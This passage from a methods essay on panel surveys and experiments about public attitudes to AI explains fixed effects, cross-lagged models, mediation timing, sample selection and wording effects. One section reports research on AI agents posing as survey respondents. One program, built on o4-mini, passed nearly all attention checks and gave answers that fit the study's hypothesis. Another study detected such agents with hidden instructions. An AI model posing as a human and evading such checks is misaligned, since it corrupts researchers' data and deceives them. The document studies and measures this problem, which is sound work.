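A regression on the first wave alone gives a slope of 1.1, more than twice the true effect, because the people who dislike technology also see more risk. Comparing each person's answers across waves gives the correct effect of 0.5, since A and C each saw one more point of risk and wanted half a point more regulation, while B and D did not change.

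Researchers call this method fixed effects. They write each answer as:

support = fixed part of the person + b × perceived risk + effect of the wave + error

They then subtract each person's average on each question from that person's answers to it. A averages 5.5 for perceived risk and 5.75 for support, so A's scores become −0.5 and 0.5 for risk, and −0.25 and 0.25 for support. The fixed part is the same in both waves, so the subtraction removes it. People like B and D show how much support would have changed anyway, so researchers can estimate the effect of the wave. With two waves, the method is equivalent to regressing changes in support on changes in perceived risk.

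The subtraction removes the effects of stable traits, including ones nobody measured or thought of. These include a dislike of technology, an anxious temperament and a lifelong habit of choosing high numbers, which are three of the main alternative explanations for the correlations in earlier sections. This works fully only if a trait affects answers equally in both waves. If people's dislike of technology began to matter more for their views on regulation after ChatGPT's release, the subtraction wouldn't fully remove its effect.

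The method also removes every stable cause that researchers might want to study, so it can't estimate the effect of a person's upbringing, for example, or of schooling that ended before the panel began.

### Problems that remain after the subtraction

*A Unified Framework of Longitudinal Models* divides omitted variables into those that stay constant over time and those that change. Fixed effects regression controls only for the constant ones. Someone whose employer replaces half the department with AI between survey waves may come to see AI as more dangerous and also, for financial reasons, want the government to restrict it. The regression would attribute one change to the other, even though the replacement caused both.

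Reverse causation also remains possible. Someone may come to oppose AI and then start to see it as dangerous. If both changes happen between the same two survey waves, the data will look the same as if the fear had come first.

Random measurement error causes more trouble in a fixed-effects analysis than in a single survey. Real opinions change slowly, so subtraction removes much of the real variation in answers but none of the random error. If the scores vary equally in both waves, the reliability of the change is:

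(reliability of each score − correlation between waves) / (1 − correlation between waves)

The perceived-risk index in the AIMS supplement had a reliability of 0.88. If people's scores in two waves correlated at 0.7, the change in scores would have a reliability of 0.60, and a true effect of 0.50 would look like 0.30. If the scores correlated at 0.8, the same effect would look like 0.20. A small fixed-effects estimate may therefore mean that stable traits inflated the survey correlation, or that the change scores are mostly error.

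### Which attitude comes first?

Fixed-effects models of this kind relate attitudes measured in the same wave, and Zyphur, Voelkle and colleagues (2020), in *From Data to Causes II*, class them as "static" for that reason. The cross-lagged panel model instead uses each attitude in one wave to predict both attitudes in the next:

support₂ = c × support₁ + d × risk₁ + error

risk₂ = a × risk₁ + b × support₁ + error

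The coefficients a and c measure how stable each attitude is. The cross-lagged coefficients are d, from earlier risk to later support, and b, from earlier support to later risk. If d is positive and b is zero, researchers usually conclude that perceived risk increases support, rather than support increasing perceived risk.

*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that this conclusion can be wrong when attitudes are partly stable traits. The cross-lagged model accounts for stability by making each score depend on the one before it. But when an attitude is partly a trait, people tend to return to their own usual level, and the previous score is only a rough measure of that level.

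Suppose that a stable trait accounts for 70% of the variance in perceived risk, another accounts for 70% of the variance in support, and the two traits correlate at 0.8. Everything else is random fluctuation, and neither attitude affects the other. Each attitude would then correlate with itself at 0.70 across waves, and the two attitudes would correlate at 0.56 both within and across waves. The cross-lagged coefficient would be:

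d = (0.56 − 0.56 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.24

The coefficient b would be the same. In a panel of 1,000 people, both coefficients would be highly significant, and the researchers would report that fear and support for regulation reinforce each other. The false effect arises because a person's perceived risk in wave 1 contains information about their usual level of support that a single measure of support misses.

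Hamaker and colleagues found that the cross-lagged panel model can be wrong about whether an effect exists, which of two effects is larger, and whether an effect is positive or negative. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports simulations in which the model was very likely to find spurious effects under realistic assumptions and sometimes underestimated real ones.

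### Technology news and support for AI

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used panel data to study whether following technology news increases support for AI. They questioned 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again six months later. Both waves included questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a five-point index of support. They used respondents' news habits from the first wave only, so a fixed-effects analysis was not possible. Their main regression is one half of a cross-lagged model:

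support₂ = 0.48 × support₁ + 0.10 × news₁ + controls

Brewer and colleagues conclude that people who follow technology news nearly every day "reported around a third of a point more positive change" than those who follow it less than a few times a month. The two groups are three steps apart on the scale, and the coefficient is 0.10 per step. But the coefficient compares people who gave the same answers about AI in March, so it is not the difference between the groups' average changes.

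In March, each step up in news use was associated with about 0.11 points more support. If that gap had stayed the same until September, the regression would still have given news a coefficient of about 0.06 (0.11 × 0.52). The published coefficients imply that the gap grew to about 0.15 points per step (0.10 + 0.48 × 0.11). Support among the most frequent news followers changed by about 0.13 points more than support among the least frequent, rather than 0.30. These figures are approximate because the March regression had a larger sample and slightly different controls.

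The two figures depend on different assumptions. The first is the effect of news if people with the same support in March would otherwise have had the same support in September, whatever their news habits. The second is the effect if the gap in support between frequent and infrequent followers would otherwise have stayed constant. The second assumption is more plausible if enthusiasm for technology is a stable trait that leads people both to follow the news and to support AI.

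Panels also lose people. In this one, 38% of the first sample did not take part again. Those who stayed had started with almost the same average support as the full sample (2.57 compared with 2.53), but the people who left might still have changed differently.

### Separating people from their fluctuations

Hamaker and colleagues proposed an alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It divides each score into three parts:

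score = average of everyone in that wave + the person's stable difference from the average + a temporary deviation

The model estimates cross-lagged effects only between the temporary deviations. A positive effect of perceived risk would mean that people who see more risk than is usual for them in one wave tend to want more regulation than usual in the next. In the example above, where the fluctuations were random, the model would correctly show no effect in either direction.

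The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model needs at least three waves. Two attitudes measured in two waves provide ten variances and covariances. The older cross-lagged panel model, which has no random intercepts, estimates exactly ten quantities from them, so it fits any two-wave data perfectly and its fit isn't evidence for or against it. The random-intercept model has 13 quantities to estimate, too many for two waves. Three waves provide 21 variances and covariances for 20 quantities, just enough for a weak test of fit.

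Some researchers still prefer the older model. They argue that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences between people, as Hamaker (2023) reports in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*. Someone who read an alarming book about AI in 2022 may have worried about AI and favoured regulation ever since. In a panel that began in 2023, those opinions would look like stable traits, and the random-intercept model would exclude them from its estimate of the effect of worry. This is a fair objection to treating that estimate as the whole effect of worry, but it doesn't make the older model's estimates correct.

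Neither model controls for causes that change over time. If a month of bad news about AI companies increases some people's distrust, and distrust affects perceived risk immediately but policy views only later, perceived risk will predict later policy support in both models.

### Mediation takes time

An indirect effect combines two steps, and each takes time. Reading about AI may make people more worried over the following weeks, and worry may gradually change their views on regulation. A cross-sectional mediation analysis uses people's current worry in place of how worried they were when they formed those views.

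*Bias in Cross-Sectional Analyses of Longitudinal Mediation* (Maxwell and Cole, 2007) uses an invented study of 100 families to show how badly estimates of how one thing leads to another can go wrong when all the data come from one point in time. The study tests whether parents' depression leads to depression in their children through problematic parenting.

| | One wave | Three waves |
|---|---|---|
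| Indirect effect through parenting | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Direct effect | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Share of the total effect that parenting mediates | 19% | 88% |

Parenting looks almost irrelevant in the single wave, but the three waves show that it mediates nearly the whole effect. The parents' depression is quite stable, so its current level is a good guide to its past level, which affected the child through past parenting. Holding current parenting constant doesn't block that route, so the remaining association appears in the regression as a direct effect. The bias can also go the other way. In a sequel, Maxwell, Cole and Mitchell (2011) showed that a cross-sectional analysis can find a substantial indirect effect when the true longitudinal one is zero.

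Maxwell and Cole also reviewed 72 mediation studies that five psychology journals published in 2005. More than half were cross-sectional or analysed their data as if they were. Only seven allowed time for the cause to affect the mediator and for the mediator to affect the outcome, and only one of those also adjusted for earlier levels of both the mediator and the outcome.

Measuring the variables in the right order does not remove the need for sequential ignorability. Someone who becomes worried in March and wants regulation in June may have lost trust in AI companies in February, which could have caused both changes. A commentary co-written by Jo and Stuart on the 2011 paper uses potential outcomes to set out the assumptions that longitudinal mediation still requires.

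### The gap between waves

Researchers often choose the time between waves for reasons of cost, but the choice affects the result, as Selig, Preacher and Little (2012) emphasise. Suppose that 60% of a deviation in perceived risk and 80% of a deviation in support carry over from one month to the next, and that one extra point of perceived risk raises support by 0.10 points a month later. The same process would produce these cross-lagged coefficients:

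| Months between waves | Coefficient of earlier risk on later support |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.03 |
| 17 | 0.01 |

The coefficient rises because support builds up while perceived risk is still high, then falls as both return to normal. With a gap of 17 months, as in the Swiss survey, the effect would probably be too small to detect, even in a panel of thousands. Two panels with different gaps could also lead to different conclusions about the same process. A panel's result therefore applies only to the interval between its waves, and finding no lagged effect after a year doesn't show that there was no effect.

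### Social media, fairness and threat

*Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI* (2024) reports a nationally representative two-wave survey of 5,110 people about algorithms, facial recognition and driverless passenger vehicles. According to its abstract, social media use predicted more positive attitudes towards all three "indirectly through increased perceived AI fairness and reduced perceived AI threat". The words "increased" and "reduced" suggest that people's views changed, but a mediation analysis can produce this result merely because heavier social media users rated AI more favourably than lighter users did.

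What a second wave adds to such a claim depends on when researchers measure each of its three variables. If they measure each variable only once, at least two must come from the same wave. Maxwell and Cole call this a half-longitudinal design.

| Design | Where the order of measurement helps | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Social media use first; fairness, threat and attitudes later | Later perceptions can't have caused earlier social media use | Whether perceptions change attitudes or the reverse |
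| Social media use, fairness and threat first; attitudes later | Later attitudes can't have caused earlier perceptions | Whether social media use changes perceptions or the reverse |
| Everything in both waves | Researchers can adjust each step for earlier levels of its outcome | Whether the two steps, which both cover the same interval, would be the same in the next one |

Even in the first two designs, measuring the supposed effect later doesn't establish the direction of causation, because attitudes are stable. People who dislike AI in the second wave probably disliked it in the first, and that earlier dislike could have affected how fair they thought AI was.

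A stable confounder is a problem in every row. People who enjoy new technology may use social media more, think algorithms are fairer and look forward to driverless cars. If the researchers measured everything twice, they could remove this trait with fixed effects, but the random-intercept model needs more than two waves. The associations are precise because the sample is large (5,110 people), and they are informative about the population because it is nationally representative. By itself, the study does not establish that using social media improves anyone's opinion of AI.

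### Randomising information within a panel

Researchers can combine the strengths of panels and experiments by randomising what people learn partway through a panel. In the first wave, they would measure perceived risk and support for regulation. A few weeks later, a random half of respondents would read an expert forecast about AI's dangers, and everyone would rate the risk again. In a third wave a month later, researchers would measure both attitudes without giving anyone new information.

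Randomisation would identify the forecast's average immediate effect on perceived risk and its average effect on both attitudes a month later. A lasting effect on support would be hard to attribute to people remembering the text and trying to be consistent. The first wave would also make the estimates more precise. If earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for them removes about half of the unexplained variance (0.7² = 0.49), so the study needs about half as many people. For the effect of autonomy on support for bans in the last Corion experiment, that would mean a little over 4,000 participants instead of more than 8,000.

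A study that follows the same people over time would still randomise the forecast they see rather than the risk they perceive. Estimating the effect of perceived risk would therefore require either assuming that the forecast affects the outcome only through perceived risk (the exclusion restriction) or using several forecasts that change perceived risk by different amounts. Fixed effects would remove stable differences between people who became more worried and people who didn't, but not differences in how they react to new information.

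People may also leave the panel because of what they read, which can bias the comparison in the same way as excluding people who fail attention checks. If the most frightened respondents skip the last wave, the forecast will seem to have less effect on support than it did. Researchers should compare how many people leave each group and what those people said in the first wave.

Answering the first questionnaire can change people, for instance by prompting them to read more about AI. Random assignment spreads this evenly between the groups, so the comparison remains fair, but the forecast may affect people differently if they have already spent 20 minutes thinking about AI. Researchers can test for this by adding new respondents in the second wave and randomising the forecast among them too.

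## How far do results carry beyond one sample, one wording and one year?

A panel experiment like this would estimate effects on the people who took part, from the texts they read, in the months when they answered. Whether the results hold for other people depends on how respondents were sampled, since random sampling makes them resemble a population. Random assignment of what each respondent reads makes the groups resemble each other, but it doesn't make the sample more representative.

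For the AIMS supplement, Pauketat and colleagues recruited US adults from online panels and balanced the sample against the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. Balancing makes the results more credible as statements about US adults, though the sampling wasn't strictly random. One such result is that perceived risk and support for slowing AI correlated at about 0.60 in 2023. Balancing doesn't explain the correlation. If a dislike of technology produces it, the same would be true in a survey of every US adult.

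*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite strengths. The analysis covers 815 US volunteers on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, who gave their views on AI before and after reading a randomly assigned set of articles. Articles warning of catastrophic risks substantially changed people's views. The other sets described AI neutrally, and whether their language made it sound human had little or no effect. Random assignment makes these findings causal, apart from any bias from excluding 85 people who failed a reading test after the texts. But the findings are about English speakers who use Prolific and chose to spend up to an hour on AI for $16.50.

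How much that matters depends on whether the effect varies between people:

average effect = share of AI users × effect on users + share of others × effect on others

Suppose a warning raises perceived risk by 0.2 points among people who use AI and by 0.6 points among people who don't. If 90% of an experiment's volunteers use AI, the experiment will find an average effect of 0.24 points. In a population where half use it, the average effect is 0.40 points. Researchers can reweight the volunteers' results to match the population, but only if they know which traits change the effect and have enough volunteers of each kind.

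### Who joins a survey about AI

In an earlier example, frequent users of AI looked less worried than other people only because worry and frequent use both led people to finish the questionnaire. Selection can also create a positive association, or no association. If half of 10,000 people are interested in AI, half are worried about it, and the two are unrelated, each of the four combinations of interest and worry has 2,500 people.

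| What affects joining | Neither joins | Interested only | Worried only | Both | Worried, among interested respondents | Worried, among other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and worry each add 20 points | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Interest and worry each double the rate | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| Only the combination matters | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 50% |

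The last two columns follow from the rates at which the four kinds of people join. Selection creates an association unless the rate for "both" times the rate for "neither" equals the product of the other two rates, as it does in the second row. Researchers seldom know these rates, so they usually can't tell which row describes their sample.

Weighting a sample by age or income doesn't remove the association if interest and worry affect joining within every age and income group. Even weighting respondents so that half are interested and half are worried would correct those two percentages but wouldn't change the odds ratio between interest and worry. An invitation that doesn't mention the topic would help more, because people can't decide whether to join based on a topic they don't know about. Hou and colleagues invited people to a study about perceptions of AI, so both interest and worry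 could have affected who joined. This doesn't bias their comparison between texts, because people joined before being randomly assigned, but it could bias correlations between the volunteers' attitudes.

### Careless, fraudulent and AI-generated answers

Some survey answers come from programs and don't express anyone's attitude. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completed surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program gave each simulated respondent an age, education and party, and kept a record of earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and cost about five cents per survey.

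Westwood showed that such fraud is possible but did not measure how common it is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a survey's checks is much easier than keeping a credible account on a panel that monitors its members. They also distinguish AI agents that complete whole surveys from people who get help with a few answers. Two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

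Two studies from 2026 give very different estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used tests such as typing patterns and hidden instructions that only an AI would read. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 41% on a service using Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and five other platforms fell in between. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses but at most 1% elsewhere.

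Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Someone who looks up an answer and pastes it can fail the first study's tests without being an AI agent. The first study also had only 76 to 205 people per platform, so the true rate on Prolific could easily be 3% or 10% rather than the 6% it found. The second study was larger, but Prolific funded it and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't check that tool. Both studies support avoiding MTurk, and neither suggests that AI agents make up a large share of respondents on the better panels.

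Careless and dishonest respondents seem to be a bigger problem than AI-generated answers. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 Americans from panels that anyone can join. 18% claimed at least one of four virtually impossible things, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Only about 1% gave written answers that were probably AI-generated, though subtler ones may have been missed.

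### How bad answers change correlations

People often assume that careless answers only add noise and so weaken correlations. This is true if careless people answer at random and have the same average as everyone else. If their averages differ, they add a covariance of:

share careless × share attentive × gap on the first question × gap on the second

In the table, 10% of respondents answer at random, and all scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

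| Correlation among attentive people | Careless people have the same averages | They average 1.5 higher on both questions | They average 1.5 higher on one and lower on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Careless and attentive respondents are likely to have very different average scores when most people answer near one end of the scale. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, found this with psychiatric symptoms. Careless respondents averaged 10.2 on a scale of manic symptoms and attentive ones 3.9, because random answers to questions about rare symptoms raise the score. Larger samples made false findings more likely, since the false correlation between task behaviour and symptoms stayed the same size while the margin of error shrank.

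Questions about AI minds can have the same problem. In the Polish study of Sophia, the average answer on whether the robot has a soul was 1.20 out of 5. If 11 of the 223 respondents had answered at random, about nine of them would have appeared to think it might have one, and those nine would make up at least a fifth of everyone who appeared to think so. Perceived risk and support for slowing AI had averages nearer the middle of their scales, so random answers would mostly weaken the correlation between them.

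Other careless respondents say yes to everything. In a 2020 study by Pew Research Center, 78% of bogus respondents approved of President Trump and 84% approved of Obamacare. The same habit would lead people to agree both that AI is dangerous and that the government should slow it down.

AI-generated answers can distort survey estimates of attitudes toward AI. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Responses that failed their tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the rest. Removing them lowered the MTurk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average among people surveyed in person.

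Careless respondents distort randomised comparisons less, because random assignment spreads them evenly between the groups. People who ignore the text shrink its measured effect but don't create a false one. If 18% ignore it, a true effect of 10 points will look like 8.2. Random assignment doesn't protect mediation analysis in this way, because careless answers can still create a false relationship between the mediator and the outcome.

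AI agents read the text, however, and may give answers that fit the hypothesis it suggests. Westwood's program answered the questions from an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy. The difference was 34 percentage points for the program and about 9 for people in an earlier study. If one respondent in ten were such an agent, the apparent effect would rise from 9 to 11.5 points. In a second experiment, on welfare, the program's effect was only 3 points too large. The hypothesis would be unusually easy to guess in an experiment on whether frightening articles about AI increase fear.

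### "AI", "robots" and named chatbots

The wording of a question can change people's answers even when the system it describes is the same. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) randomly varied the term used for a decision-making system in two studies with 397 and 622 participants. Using different terms, such as "robot", "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence", changed people's views of the system's properties, such as its complexity, and of how far they could trust it.

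Hou and colleagues found that wording had little effect, but they changed phrases within several pages of explanation. Langer and colleagues often gave participants little besides the term itself, so the term had more influence on what people imagined. The studies also measured different outcomes, and ChatGPT came out between them.

In the AIMS supplement, some statements were about "AI", some about "robots/AIs" and others about "chatbots" or large language models. "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally" might bring to mind a violent machine, while the same statement about ChatGPT might bring to mind bad medical advice. Every respondent saw the same term in the same statement, so researchers can't separate the effect of a term from the effect of the rest of the sentence. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* argues that the variety of terms makes the research more robust, which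 would be true if the researchers had randomised them.

Researchers could randomly assign a third of a sample to each of the terms "robots/AIs", "AI" and "ChatGPT" in otherwise identical questions. They should then compare correlations and treatment effects as well as averages, since a term can make everyone more worried without changing how worry relates to policy views. Such tests need large samples, because detecting a difference in treatment effect between two terms takes about four times as many people as detecting the effect itself, even when the difference is as large as the effect.

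### AIs that don't exist

Much of the evidence on moral consideration is about imaginary systems, such as Corion and the emulated factory worker. Researchers can give an invented AI any combination of traits, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of each one. But respondents have no habits, costs or commercial interests connected with an invented AI, so someone who would grant rights to a fictional assistant may still object when a real one refuses to work.

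The AIMS supplement also asked what we should do if a large language model develops the capacity to suffer, for example whether we must give more attention to its welfare. A respondent can strongly agree while being certain that no such model will ever suffer. Agreement is therefore evidence that respondents hold a moral principle, not that they are concerned about today's chatbots.

Conditional questions like this also hold the supposed cause constant, because everyone has to imagine a model that can suffer. Differences in whether people think current models can suffer should therefore not affect their answers. Yet Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw more mind in current models tended to agree more with the conditional statements. Either respondents did not fully accept the premise, or something else, such as a liking for AI or a habit of agreeing, contributed to the correlation.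 Testing the standard hypothesis about mind perception requires unconditional questions about existing systems.

### From attitudes to actions

Attitudes do not translate directly into behaviour, as Dreksler and colleagues point out. The AIMS supplement asked whether people would consider donating to organisations that work on AI's existential risks, and they could say yes without giving any money. In the 2022 survey of AI moral consideration, donations of real money were almost uncorrelated with perceived mind, though this was weak evidence because people could give to causes unrelated to AI.

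An effect on attitudes may also not carry over to behaviour. In the experiment on AI in schoolwork, a warning increased parents' support for a ban by 13 percentage points but hardly changed what they would pay for their own child's subscription. These results are compatible because a ban would apply to every child, whereas a parent who gives up AI alone may put their own child at a disadvantage. A researcher who had measured only support for a ban would have predicted the wrong effect on sales.

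Small effects on behaviour are hard to detect. In the experiment with political statements about AI, about one person signed a petition for every 14 who said they would. If a message raised willingness by 3 points and the same proportion followed through, actual signatures would rise by about 0.2 points. A study would need more than 100,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Votes are even harder to predict, because candidates also take positions on other issues.

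How people treat a chatbot is easier to observe. Researchers could randomly assign the texts about sentience, have participants work with a chatbot that makes mistakes, and count insults and apologies. In a related but more limited test, Hou and colleagues asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. After reading about AI's dangers, participants described the chatbot in more human-like terms.

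### From 2023 to late 2026

Dreksler and colleagues warn that findings about AI attitudes can become outdated quickly as the technology and public awareness develop. Far more people use AI in late 2026 than in 2023, when only 20% of AIMS respondents had ever talked with an AI. In the invented example from earlier, a warning has an effect of 0.2 points on AI users and 0.6 on others. Its average effect would have been 0.52 points when 20% of people used AI, and would be 0.32 if 70% do now. Even this adjustment assumes that recent users react like the early ones, who were probably more enthusiastic about technology.

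Several other things would also have to stay the same for a 2023 effect to hold.

| What must stay stable | Why it may have changed | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| What people mean by "AI" | They may now think of a tool they use at work instead of a film robot | Ask what they had in mind |
| What they already believe | More of them may have heard the warning before | Measure beliefs before the message |
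| What the policy question means | "More regulation" depends on the rules already in force | Name a specific rule |
| Who answers, and how | Panels may have more AI-generated answers or stricter screening | Use the same recruitment and report failed checks |

What the second row describes can reduce a message's average effect without changing how much the underlying belief matters. Suppose a warning raises support for regulation by 10 points among people who have never heard it and has no effect on anyone else. If 70% had not heard it in 2023 and 20% have not heard it now, its average effect falls from 7 points to 2. The average falls because more people have already heard the warning, and perceived risk could still affect policy views as much as it did in 2023.

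Comparing an old study with a new one rarely shows which of these things changed, especially if the researchers also redesigned their texts, as they did between the Corion experiments. A better approach is to recruit one new sample and randomly give half of it the 2023 materials and the other half an updated version. A difference between the halves must come from the materials. If the old materials now have a different effect than they had in 2023, the cause is either chance or a change in the people, their circumstances or how researchers recruited them.
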